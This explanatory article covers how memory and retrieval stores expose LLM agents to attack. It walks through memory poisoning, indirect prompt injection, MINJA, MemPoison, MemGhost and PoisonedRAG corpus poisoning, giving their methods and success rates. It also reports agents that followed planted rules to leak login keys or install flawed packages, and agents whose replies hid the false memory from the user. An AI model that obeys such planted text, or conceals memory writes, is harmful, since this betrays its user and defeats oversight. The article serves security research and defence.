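# How memory and retrieval stores influence LLM agents, and what this means for agent security

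## Agent memory, retrieval stores and network isolation

An LLM agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools (run a shell command, search a folder, send an email) and act on the results. Many agents now have what security engineers call persistent memory, which means records that the agent or its software saves in one session and can read in a later one. A session is one bounded run, after which the software discards the conversation history. The saved records can include facts about the user, notes on a project and records of earlier work. Agents also look things up in retrieval stores, which are collections that other people fill, such as a company's document index.

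Memory and retrieval stores matter for security because much of the text in them comes from someone other than the agent's user. Cutting the agent off from the network is a common protection, and it stops the agent from fetching a hostile web page. But text from such a page may already be in a store that the agent is allowed to read.

### One step of an agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to run a tool. For a tool request, the software runs the tool, appends its output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model returns a final answer.

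A model's context is all the text it receives at one step. Codex resends the whole history with every query and doesn't rely on a conversation stored on the server, so the model has only its context and what it learned in training to work from. Anything else can influence its next action only by entering the context.

Each item in a Codex prompt also has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. The system role ranks highest, followed by developer, user and assistant. Codex reads some of its instructions from files on disk and inserts them under the user role. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, similarly sends its main instruction file to the model as a user message. Text from a file can therefore have the same rank as text the user has just typed.

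### The stores in use

ChatGPT's memory for facts about a user, the simplest kind of memory, has become more automatic. When OpenAI launched the feature in April 2024, the model saved a fact mostly on a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. From April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process compiled memories from past chats without anyone asking, and the 2026 version also revises them as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" later becomes a statement that the user went. The system then words the stored sentence itself, and the user may never have seen it. The same fact can also be stored in several places. On its help page about memory, OpenAI tells users who want something forgotten to remove it from the memory summary, the saved memories, the chats, the file library and any connected apps.

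Coding agents mostly store memory in plain files. Claude Code has two kinds. People write CLAUDE.md files and usually share them with their team through version control. The agent writes the other kind, which Anthropic calls auto memory and which is on by default in sessions on the user's own machine. Auto memory holds notes on the user's preferences, corrections the user has made, ongoing work and where to find things outside the project. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files until the user or the agent edits or deletes them, so a note can remain after the transcript that would explain it has been deleted.

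Codex can build memory from records of past tasks, though the feature is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. Once a user turns it on, Codex waits for a finished conversation to go idle, has a model extract what looks useful, consolidates the extracts into local files and adds them to future sessions. The files hold summaries, longer-lived entries and supporting evidence from the earlier work. One setting excludes any conversation that used web search or outside tools from memory, which suggests that OpenAI considered the problem of text from outside sources entering memory.

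Summaries also replace history within a single long conversation. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a Codex conversation passes a threshold, the software replaces the full record with a shorter list of items, a procedure called compaction. Bolin writes that the list includes an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the earlier conversation. Text the agent read before compaction may still influence its work, even though the original passages are gone from the context and the user cannot read the encrypted item to check.

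Document indexes existed before agents did. Usually, software splits documents into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and answers a query with the few passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. Memory systems use the same technique and add to it. Some extract separate facts, some link notes to one another, and some build a graph of people and things.

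The last kind, the shared cache, is easy to overlook because it looks like browsing. By default, Codex's web search returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI says in *Agent approvals & security* that it does this to reduce exposure to hostile live content, and that users should still treat the results as untrusted. That seems right, because caching changes when a page is fetched and who fetches it, but not who wrote it.

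### What is stored and what is read

All these stores support two operations. A write puts text into a store, whether the agent does it or some other process. A read copies text from a store into the agent's context. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks that work through memory, set out a notation that fits nearly every case. Number the sessions 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let $x_t$ be the user's request in session $t$, let $\tau_t$ be the full record of that session (the request, each action, each tool result and the final response), and let $M_t$ be the state of the memory once the session is over. Memory starts empty, $M_0 = \emptyset$. Then

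$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t).$$

The first equation describes the write, where $U$ is whatever the system does with a finished session, such as copying it, picking out facts, merging them with old ones, or rewording them. The second describes the read, where $\rho$ is the way the system picks records and $c_t$ is the text it returns, which the software adds to the request before the model begins to reason. The subscripts show that a session reads what earlier sessions stored, so a sentence the agent encounters in session 3 becomes part of $M_3$ and can first come back in $c_4$.

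$\tau_t$ includes tool results, so a web page or an email that the agent opened in passing goes into the memory write along with everything the user said.

The notation is slightly simplified because it has one read at the start of a session and one write at the end, whereas Claude Code reads and writes its memory files throughout. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by describing the context at every step as a combination of the system's instructions, the current session's history, the current input, and whatever part of the stored state the system has retrieved at that step. The shorter form is enough for most purposes if we remember that $\rho$ may run many times.

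Both versions distinguish $M$ from $c$. The store may hold thousands of records, of which a session may read five. A hostile record has no effect on the model unless a read returns it. Xie and colleagues say that the stored state determines what can survive, while the part the system reads determines what influences a given run. Someone who inspects the store can learn what could reach the agent, but they need a log of reads to learn what did.

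Records reach the context by two routes, and which route a record takes makes a large difference to an attacker. Some records load at the start of every session regardless of the request, so $\rho$ ignores $x_t$. Others load only when a search matches them to the request or the agent opens the file.

Claude Code uses both routes. At launch, it loads the full text of any CLAUDE.md file in the working directory or the directories above it, provided the file is no larger than 4 MiB. Auto memory has an index file, MEMORY.md, and its first 200 lines or 25KB, whichever comes first, load at the start of every conversation. Detailed notes are in separate topic files that the agent opens when it needs them. All folders in a code repository share one memory directory. An attacker who can alter the text that loads by default therefore doesn't have to guess what the user will ask. A false line near the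 top of the index reaches every later session in that repository that has auto memory on, whatever the task, while the same line in a topic file reaches only sessions where the agent opens that file.

Anthropic describes both kinds of file as context, not enforced configuration, and recommends other mechanisms for blocking an action outright. The model may ignore a line loaded from memory, or follow one it should have ignored.

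### Network isolation in coding agents

Network isolation prevents an agent's process from connecting to outside machines, or limits it to a short approved list. OpenAI's Codex has it on by default. On a user's own computer, the operating system blocks network access for the commands Codex runs and lets them write only to the active workspace. In the cloud version, setup scripts first install what the project needs, with full internet access. OpenAI removes any configured secrets before the agent starts, and the agent then runs without internet access unless the user enables it.

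The user has to turn on Claude Code's local sandbox. Once it runs, all traffic from sandboxed commands goes through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each destination. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* states that the proxy starts with no approved domains and that Claude Code asks the user the first time a command needs a new one. Anthropic's cloud version is looser by default, since sessions can reach package registries and other domains on an approved list, but nothing else through their network.

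Saying that an agent "has no network access" is imprecise, because in both products the sandbox covers only the process that runs shell commands and any programs those commands start. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that the user adds through MCP servers (the Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting outside tools to an agent) have to enforce their own limits. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files also run outside the sandbox, under a separate system of permission rules.

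The software that assembles the context also runs outside the sandbox. In Codex's ordinary set-up it could hardly run inside, because Codex reaches its model by sending web requests to a server. This software also reads the memory files and places them in the prompt. That requires no shell command or outside connection, so rules that restrict connections don't prevent it. Sandboxed commands can often read the memory files too. By default, Claude Code lets them read the entire computer except for certain denied directories.

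A stricter arrangement puts the whole agent inside a container or a virtual machine, but its memory may still carry over from earlier runs. OpenAI's example container for Codex keeps the Codex configuration on storage that persists between runs, and Codex by default stores its memories in the same home directory as its configuration. Unless someone sets it up differently, the memories are most likely available inside the container too.

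### Prompt injection, integrity and confidentiality

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction. It is possible because the model receives instructions, requests and data as one sequence of text. Role labels indicate which text the model should weigh more heavily, but nothing in the mechanism forces it to treat a passage only as data. An attacker can inject text directly, by typing it into the agent's input, or indirectly, by putting it in a web page, document or email for the agent to read.

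In an example from Yang and colleagues, an email falsely claims that the user wants outgoing invoices also sent to a certain address. An agent without memory that acts on this claim may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save it as a user preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has dropped out of the context.

In security, integrity concerns who can influence what the agent does, and confidentiality concerns who can learn something from it. The invoice attack first violates integrity, when the agent mistakes a stranger's claim for its user's wish, and then confidentiality, when the invoices go out.

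Vendors justify network isolation mainly as a way to protect confidentiality. Anthropic warns that without it, a compromised agent could send out sensitive files, such as the keys that log a user in to other machines. Isolation also gives integrity some protection, because an agent that cannot fetch a new page cannot take instructions from one. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists prompt injection among the risks of turning it on. But isolation only blocks text that would arrive during the session, not text that arrived earlier, as an invented example shows.

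Last week, in session 1, a developer asked an agent with web access why a build was slow. The agent read a page whose author had planted a false claim that a certain security check was obsolete and that projects should leave it out. The agent fixed the build, and at the end of the session its software saved a one-line note about the check among the project's conventions. The note was now part of $M_1$ but had not yet caused any harm.

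Today the developer switches the network off and makes a request, $x_2$, for an unrelated change to the build script. Before the model starts, the software loads the project's notes into $c_2$, including the line about the check, which is worded as a project convention and doesn't mention a web page. The model edits the script and drops the check. The proxy reports no blocked connection because no process tried to open one. The page's author learns nothing from the session, so confidentiality has held, but the author's sentence has changed what goes into the build.

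## How outside text gets into memory and retrieval stores

The attacker in the build-script example controlled only one web page. They had no access to the developer's machine and never wrote to the agent. Yang and colleagues model this as a single substitution, in which the attacker replaces one tool result $o_{t_0,i}$ with an altered version $\tilde{o}_{t_0,i}$ in some session $t_0$. The attack requires only this substitution and at least one later session, because the memory write uses a session record that includes tool results.

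Security researchers use the term "memory poisoning" for putting false facts or instructions into persistent memory so that a later read retrieves them. An attacker may do this through tool results, an ordinary account on an agent that many people share, or the ability to add documents to an index or edit a memory file. These routes differ in what the attacker must control and in how much the text is rewritten before it reaches the store.

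### Text that the agent reads and saves

An agent with a memory tool can save a sentence whenever its model decides to. To plant a claim in memory, an attacker has to place text somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page, an email, a shared document or a code repository, and the text has to get the model to save the claim. The attacker can't see the memory or watch what the agent does. The model usually words the stored sentence itself.

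*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways outside text can get into an agent's memory. The text may contain an explicit request to remember something, which the model follows as though it came from the user. Or the text may contain only a plausible claim, which the model saves because it has standing instructions to keep relevant information. To use an explicit request, the attacker only needs to know that the agent acts on natural language. A plausible claim has to fit a saving policy that the attacker may never have seen, but these policies are often vague and leave most of the decision to the model.

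In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured how often such text gets into an assistant's memory. They studied an attack they call sleeper memory poisoning, in which a document leads an assistant to store a fabricated fact about its user, and the fact has no effect until the assistant recalls it in a later conversation. One language model proposed a general template meant to work across documents and fit any false memory. The researchers tried it on a batch of documents, and a second model explained the failures so that the first could revise it.

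The 700 test cases paired documents from 15 sources (news, court filings, patents, code and others) with a memory to plant. In 500 cases the memory was about conversation, such as what the user believes or prefers, and in the other 200 it was about what the assistant should do with its tools. A language model judged the results and counted a write only if the stored sentence kept the attacker's meaning.

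The researchers also compared two ways of saving memories. Either the assistant's own model saved them through a tool, or a separate program called a memory manager read the finished exchange and selected what to save. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the false memory reached the store.

| Model | Conversation, model saves | Conversation, manager saves | Tool use, model saves | Tool use, manager saves |
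|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 46.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 82.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was by far the hardest model to poison. It often refused explicitly, whereas other models ignored failed attempts without comment. But each figure in the table reflects both the model and the software around it. GPT-5.5's write rate dropped when the researchers moved it from a set-up modelled on ChatGPT to ones modelled on Claude and Gemini, which present documents and describe the memory tool differently. Sonnet stayed comparatively resistant on the tool-use cases even in more permissive set-ups, so its training probably matters too.

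Pulipaka and colleagues then tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three public web interfaces. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. The researchers had picked these attacks from ones that had already succeeded, which would explain why the figure for Claude looks inconsistent with the table. The trial is therefore good evidence that the attacks carry over to real products, but not a reliable measure of how often a fresh attempt would work.

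Email is a harder channel in one respect, since the sender doesn't know when the agent will open the message or what the user will have asked for. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write a single email that would work despite this. Their attack, MemGhost, succeeds only if the false memory reaches the store, the agent's reply doesn't reveal this to the user, and the memory affects how the agent handles an ordinary request in a later session. During training, they tried candidate emails on a local imitation of a personal agent and scored what the imitation stored and what it told its user.

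The researchers tested MemGhost on 56 cases held out of training, using a real mail server. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, stored the false memory in 96.4% of cases when it ran GPT-5.4 and checked the inbox on a schedule in the background. The attack met all three conditions in 87.5% of cases. For an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 73.2% and 71.4%, falling to 51.8% and 48.2% when a user had asked for the inbox check. MemGhost also worked after the researchers replaced file-based memory with Mem0, a memory system that retrieves records by similarity of meaning.

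The three-condition figures probably overstate the attack's success. When building the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues placed each false memory directly in the store and discarded the case if GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw didn't behave as intended. Only 108 of 200 cases remained, so the test covers memories that tend to work once they are in place. This selection should affect the write rates less.

When the user's request told the agent to list its actions, OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, but its reply hid the attempt in only 7.1%. A user who asks for such a list will usually learn of the attempt, but only after any false memory has been stored.

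*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these findings. It reports that it is difficult to get Claude Code and Codex to overwrite their own memory files using outside content. However, Gadgil and colleagues tried this only in an early exploration and did not measure a success rate. Other results suggest that their attacks may have been too simple. Zhang and colleagues also tested five simple, hand-written attacks, and neither GPT-5.4 nor Sonnet 4.6 stored a false memory from any of them. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, an attack that hid the false memory in a made-up user review succeeded less than 5% of the time with either GPT model, compared with over 90% for the refined template when the model did the saving.

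So these models seem to resist obvious attempts but not ones that an attacker has refined on a stand-in. The target may also matter, because Gadgil and colleagues tried to change instruction files, which they suspect agents treat as more privileged.

### Automatic summaries and learned procedures

Many systems write to memory without the agent deciding to save anything. An attacker still has to get text into a session, but whether the text is saved then depends on the process that condenses the session afterwards. That process may shorten the text, merge it with other statements or split it into separate facts.

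Some agents save a condensed history to persistent memory, either after compaction or when a session ends. Dash and colleagues point out that the instructions for this step typically don't ask the model to separate what the user said from what came in through tools. An attacker can influence when compaction happens by supplying long content that helps fill the context. They can also influence what the model keeps by repeating a claim across several inputs, which makes it look important.

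In Dash and colleagues' benchmark, this kind of repetition got the attacker's text into OpenClaw's memory in 45.10% of cases and into the memory of Hermes, another open-source agent, in 85.17%. Averaged over all types of attack, the rates were 34.25% for OpenClaw and 66.67% for Hermes. Dash and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but the figures measure only whether the text was written to memory.

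Both agents ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference must come from the software around the model. Hermes has a looser policy on what to save, and it starts condensing its memory at only 2,200 characters. The gap was widest for plausible claims that contained no instruction, which OpenClaw stored in 8.33% of cases and Hermes in 64.50%.

The exact rates may differ in real use. For email, Slack and web pages, the researchers put the hostile text next to the user's request and labeled it untrusted, whereas in real use the agent would fetch the text with a tool. The label may have lowered the rates, while ensuring that the text always reached the agent may have raised them.

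A separate memory manager may run after the assistant has replied, so a check on the assistant's behaviour can't stop the manager from saving a memory. Managers filtered out clumsy attempts. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the made-up user review planted conversation-related memories in 79.0% of cases when the model saved memories itself and in 5.4% when a manager saved them. Managers were much less effective against the refined template, as the table shows. Sonnet's rates were low even with a manager, presumably because the manager also reads the assistant's reply, and a reply that dismisses the planted text makes it less likely to save anything.

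Hermes can also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, called a skill. To add a step to a skill, an attacker must influence how the agent carries out the task, for instance through a document that includes an extra step. The agent then follows the stored step whenever a similar task comes up. Dash and colleagues got such steps stored in 58.33% of attempts.

They also describe how the problem could grow as Hermes revises its skills after using them. It treats any step that ran without an error as sound, so later revisions may come to depend on the planted step. Their benchmark checks only one later session, so it doesn't show how far this goes in practice.

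### Records left by other users

If many people share one agent and one memory, an attacker can be one of the users. Earlier work, such as the AgentPoison attack, assumed that the attacker could write to the memory directly. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, an attack that uses only ordinary queries and the agent's replies.

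The agents they studied store past queries along with the reasoning that answered them. When a new query arrives, the agent retrieves the most similar records and uses them as worked examples. Suppose the attacker wants the agent to confuse patient $v$ with patient $t$. They need a record of the form

$$(a_v,\ [\,b_{v,t},\ R_{a_t}\,]),$$

where $a_v$ is a normal-looking query about $v$, $R_{a_t}$ is the reasoning that would answer the same query about $t$, and $b_{v,t}$ is a false step that connects the two. A record like this teaches the agent to answer questions about one patient with another patient's data.

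The attacker can't write the record directly, so they get the agent to do it. They send a query with extra text that leads the agent to produce a false reasoning step, and the agent stores the exchange. They then repeat the query with less and less of the extra text. The agent keeps producing the false step because it has its own earlier records as examples. Eventually the agent stores an innocent-looking query together with the harmful reasoning.

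Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on a shopping agent, a hospital-records agent and a question-answering agent, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, the attack got its records stored in 98.2% of attempts and led the agent to produce the attacker's reasoning for the victim's query in 76.8%. The agents in their tests store a record only after the user gives feedback on the answer, but this offers little protection because attackers give the feedback on their own queries.

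Later work argues that these conditions were too easy. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that an agent in real use would already have many legitimate records, and hypothesizes that correct records about the victim would crowd out the false ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *MemPoison* that MINJA and similar attacks assume text is stored directly, whereas current memory systems select and rewrite what they keep.

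Wang and colleagues ran MINJA against agents that already had 2,000 harmless records. When Mem0 selected what to store, MINJA got its material stored in 17% of attempts on a personal agent, 17% on a medical agent and 53% on a financial agent. It changed the final answer in only 3%, 3% and 14% of test queries. Long reasoning is poorly preserved when Mem0 breaks it into separate facts. But MINJA also did poorly with a plain store that kept everything, changing 45%, 6% and 29% of answers. That result fits the hypothesis about existing records, although the agents and models also differed from those in the original experiments.

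The assumption of shared memory, however, has become more realistic. Wang and colleagues give the example of Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent for Slack that serves everyone in a channel and builds up memory for the whole channel. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) describes an earlier demonstration against ElizaOS, an agent that handles cryptocurrency, in which poisoned conversation history reached other users. An attacker may also need fewer interactions than MINJA requires, since *InjecMEM* (2026) presents an attack that needs only one.

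### Selective memory and false statements

A selective memory keeps only what seems useful and discards the rest. This breaks some attacks, but hostile text can still get in because a false statement can look just as useful as a true one. For example, we would want an agent to remember that a user had changed their bank account or become allergic to a medicine, so it might also store a false claim that they had.

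Wang and colleagues tested this with three selective systems: A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0. When they simply stated the false information in conversation, the systems stored it in 87% to 100% of attempts. The statements never changed an answer in these tests because later queries never retrieved them.

MemPoison, the researchers' own attack, adds a trigger, a short phrase that retrieves the planted record when included in a later query. Earlier attacks of this sort placed the trigger next to the false claim, and the memory system would drop the phrase as irrelevant, reword it, or store it separately from the claim. MemPoison combines the trigger and the claim in one sensible statement and makes the trigger resemble a name, since rewriting tends to leave names unchanged. Across the three systems, it stored the record in 91% to 100% of attempts and changed the answer in 77% to 95% of the queries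 that contained the trigger. When the researchers kept the phrase but left out the connecting statement, success against Mem0 fell to zero.

The trigger also limits the attack because it must appear in the later query. The attacker has to send that query themselves, choose a phrase the victim is likely to use, or hide the trigger in something the victim later asks the agent to read. Even so, the results suggest that selection mainly forces attackers to write claims that look worth keeping. It doesn't check whether the claims are true or who made them.

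### Documents taken into an index

To get text into a document index, an attacker needs to control a document that the indexing software will collect. The difficulty depends on which sources the index draws from. Anyone can publish a page that a web index may pick up, while a company's index may take in shared folders, support tickets or files from suppliers. In an attack called corpus poisoning, the attacker puts crafted documents in a retrieval store so that chosen queries retrieve them.

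The text changes much less on this route because splitting a document into passages doesn't alter the wording. There is also no model deciding whether a passage is worth saving. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, a plain document-style store kept the text of every attack in 100% of attempts because it kept everything.

No agent needs to be running when a document enters the index, which can happen months before anyone asks a question that retrieves it. The attacker's main difficulty is getting the passage to rank above competing ones. Wang and colleagues cite several earlier attacks, including PoisonedRAG, in which a few optimised documents were enough to steer the answers.

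### Direct edits to memory files

Direct write access to a private database is hard to get, but coding agents read memory from ordinary project files that many people can change. Santos de Moura and Güler (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, note that anyone who can get a change to such a file accepted, for example through a pull request, can steer the agent without touching the developer's prompt. Gadgil and colleagues add that developers often copy instruction files from public repositories, and they cite a demonstration in which a malicious software package altered Claude Code's memory. In all these cases, the text reaches the store word for word.

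Gadgil and colleagues tested what happens after the text arrives, not how it arrives. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and planted one of three rules in it. The rules told the agent to add code that would print the user's private login key, install an outdated package with known security flaws, or recommend a particular credit card. They then gave the agent an ordinary task ten times for each combination of model and rule.

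| Model | Prints the key | Installs the flawed package | Recommends the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

With ten trials per cell, small differences mean little. Each rule was also in a different file, so we can't tell from the columns whether the rule or its location made the difference. Still, the models clearly treated a blatant theft of credentials differently from an instruction that resembled an ordinary project requirement.

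The researchers ran sequences of three sessions and checked whether the planted rule was still in the files at the end. Opus 4.7 never printed the key, but the rule survived in every sequence because Opus tended to warn the user and leave the file alone. A later session with a weaker model could then follow the rule. GPT-5.2 removed the key-printing rule in all ten sequences, but it didn't recognise the instruction to install the flawed package as hostile. In one case, it moved that instruction from a file the agent might not have opened into AGENTS.md, which Codex loads at the start of every session.

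In the first session of these sequences, Haiku 4.5 wrote the key-printing code in 60% of trials, and in the last session it did so in 100%. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the rise to the code Haiku had already written, which made the rule look like established practice. Project code isn't usually thought of as memory, but the agent reads it in later sessions, so it can also carry an attack from one session to the next.

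### How stored text loses its source

A session record keeps the user's request separate from each tool result, but a write to memory usually produces plain sentences. In the build-script example, nothing in the saved note showed that it came from the web page. A later session can't recover that fact unless the system stored it somewhere. Security engineers use the term provenance for a record of where a piece of text came from and what it was derived from.

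Some information about where text came from is lost before anything is written to memory. Dash and colleagues argue that when a context combines text from several sources, a model can't reliably tell which source a statement came from. A summary of that context then presents the user's wishes and a stranger's claims in the same voice. If a later write merges the summary with older notes, the stranger's claim may end up in the same sentence as something the user said.

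Attackers can design text so that, once stored, it seems to come from the user or the agent. Pulipaka and colleagues designed their attack to store facts about the user, so that a claim from a document would later appear as the user's own preference. Zhang and colleagues trained their email-writing model in a way that favoured records resembling the agent's own standing notes. They rewarded the model when the stored entry matched the format and tone of legitimate entries. They also gave full credit for writes to files that load in every session and, by default, only a fifth as much for records that need a search to find them.

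One of Dash and colleagues' attacks makes the user appear to approve the write. The outside text tells the agent to save something once the user gives a common affirmative reply. This was the most successful attack on OpenClaw, working in 67.89% of cases, compared with 18.25% for a plain request to remember something. Someone reading only the conversation would see the user agree to something just before the write.

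*Is it my preference?* (2026) describes an attack through social media posts that contain no instruction to the agent. The attack exploits errors in how a memory system matches the roles in a conversation to actual people. A reviewing model classed the attackers' posts as harmless in all five scenarios, but it flagged the sleeper memory attack every time it appeared in a post. If the error arises when the memory system decides whose preference it has read, the post itself may contain nothing objectionable.

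### Comparison with stored cross-site scripting

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem, cross-site scripting, for decades. An attacker gets a website to include a script in one of its pages, and a visitor's browser runs the script as though the site had written it. In the reflected form, the site returns the script in its response to the request that carried it. In the stored form, the site saves the script, for example in a comment, and serves it to later visitors. Gadgil and colleagues compare ordinary indirect prompt injection to the reflected form and memory poisoning to the stored form.

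The comparison is useful because it separates planting the text from its effect. The attacker acts once and can then leave, and the victim encounters the text later, in a place they have reason to trust. The request that triggers it may be entirely innocent, and a log of the victim's session won't contain the attacker's actions.

The comparison with stored cross-site scripting is less useful for understanding what happens between the attacker submitting the text and the text taking effect. A website typically saves a comment as the visitor typed it, and a browser that finds a working script in the page will run it. A memory system may reword, split or discard the text, and the model may ignore what is left. Some attacks fail for these reasons, as the results for MINJA show. But rewording can also help the attacker, because it removes the signs that the text came from outside, whereas a hostile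 script stays in the website's database, where someone can find it.

Encoding, the usual fix for malicious scripts in web comments, doesn't work here either. HTML, the language of web pages, has fixed rules about which characters begin a command, so a site can encode those characters when it displays a comment, and the browser will show the script as text instead of running it. A language model has no such rules, and a planted memory may contain no command to encode, only a false statement, such as that a supplier has changed its bank account.

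## How a read chooses what the agent sees

Suppose an attacker has put a false notice about a supplier's bank account into a company's document index. Most indexes are too large for an agent to read in full, so a search picks a few passages for each request, and the attacker needs the notice to be among them.

### From a query to a few passages

In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, software looks up text in a store and gives it to a language model to answer from. Before anyone asks a question, the software splits the documents into chunks, typically a few sentences or a paragraph long, and uses an embedding model to turn each chunk into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. Developers train embedding models so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

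When a query arrives, the software turns it into a vector as well and compares it with the vector of each chunk. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a query vector $\mathbf{q}$ and a chunk vector $\mathbf{d}$,

$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d}) = \frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert}.$$

The top line is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies their lengths. With the toy vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Some systems use only the dot product, which also favours longer vectors. If every vector has length 1, both measures give the same ranking.

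The software sorts the chunks by score and copies the best $k$ into the context. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) gives 3 to 5 as common values of $k$ in production. Many systems add a keyword search, a second model that re-sorts the shortlist, or both.

Memories of past tasks are often searched by request alone. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that store each earlier request with its solution. The search compares the new request only with the old requests, then returns the matches along with their solutions. The harmful half of a planted record therefore doesn't need to resemble the query. The MINJA records described earlier exploit this by attaching false reasoning to an innocent-looking query.

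### Rank, store size and trust

An invented example with $k = 3$ shows what a planted passage has to achieve. An agent searches the index for the account to use when paying a supplier. The three highest-scoring legitimate passages are the supplier's contract (0.80), an old invoice (0.75), and a page of payment rules (0.70). Without an attack, the agent reads all three.

Once the false notice is added, it scores 0.86, so the agent reads the notice, the contract and the invoice. The payment rules drop to fourth place, and the agent doesn't see them. If those rules require staff to confirm any change of account by telephone, the attack has also hidden the instruction that might have stopped it.

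Only the order of the scores matters here. A planted passage $p$ gets in if it beats the $k$-th best honest passage for that query:

$$s(q,p) > s_{(k)}(q).$$

In the example, $s_{(3)}$ is 0.70, so a notice scoring 0.71 would also have been retrieved. If the company adds a million documents on other subjects, none of them scoring above 0.70 for this query, the agent still reads the same three passages. A larger store only helps if it holds more good passages about the same question, and a notice that scores 0.86 drops out only if three passages score higher.

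A new agent's memory may hold too few records for ranking to exclude any. If it holds three records and $k$ is 3, every search returns all three, unless the software also applies a minimum score.

Similarity measures how relevant a passage is to the question. It is calculated from two vectors, which come from the wording of the two texts, so it doesn't depend on who wrote the passage or whether it is true. A passage that gives a false account number for the supplier is just as relevant as one that gives the correct number. The attacker even has an advantage, because they can write a passage to answer that particular question, while the contract was written for a different purpose.

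### The two conditions for a planted document

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, gave the problem the form that most later work uses. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the honest texts in the store, $\Gamma$ the planted ones, and $\mathcal{E}(Q;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)$ the $k$ texts that the search returns for a question $Q$. To make the model give a chosen false answer $R$, a planted text $P$ should meet two conditions:

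- Retrieval: $P \in \mathcal{E}(Q;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)$, so the search returns $P$ for that question.
- Generation: the model answers $R$ when $P$ is the only text it has to go on.

The second condition considers $P$ alone, which is easier than real use, where $P$ usually appears beside other texts. Zou and colleagues reason that a passage that steers the model's answer by itself is more likely to do so alongside other texts.

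The two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would rank very high but contain no answer, while a persuasive false passage might not rank high enough. PoisonedRAG gives each planted text two parts, one for each condition. In its simpler version, the part that gets the text retrieved is a copy of the question, so this version needs no access to the store, the search system or the model that answers.

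The researchers took 100 factual questions from each of three datasets and planted five texts for each question. The search also returned five texts per question. With Google's PaLM 2 answering, the attack succeeded on 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, whose store held 2,681,468 honest texts. It succeeded on 99% for HotpotQA, which had about 5.2 million, and 91% for MS-MARCO, which had about 8.8 million. The success rate didn't fall steadily as the stores got larger, which fits the argument about rank.

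Their comparison with other kinds of planted text, on Natural Questions, shows both conditions at work.

| Planted text | Planted texts that the search returned | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Strings of characters tuned only for retrieval | 99% | 1% |
| A false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question plus a false passage (PoisonedRAG) | 96% | 97% |

On HotpotQA, the search returned 99% of the false passages even when the attacker did nothing extra to get them retrieved, and the attack always worked. So writing a plausible false passage on the right topic can be enough for the attack to succeed.

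The headline rates come from a setup that favours the attacker, though. PoisonedRAG planted five texts for a context with five places, and they filled 96% of those places on Natural Questions, so the context held almost no legitimate text to counter the false answer.

Later work relaxed some of the requirements. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes CorruptRAG, an attack that plants only one text per question, and reports better results than existing attacks. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) took the passages released with PoisonedRAG and deleted only the copied question, which makes the passages conspicuous. The search still returned 93% of the edited passages for their target questions.

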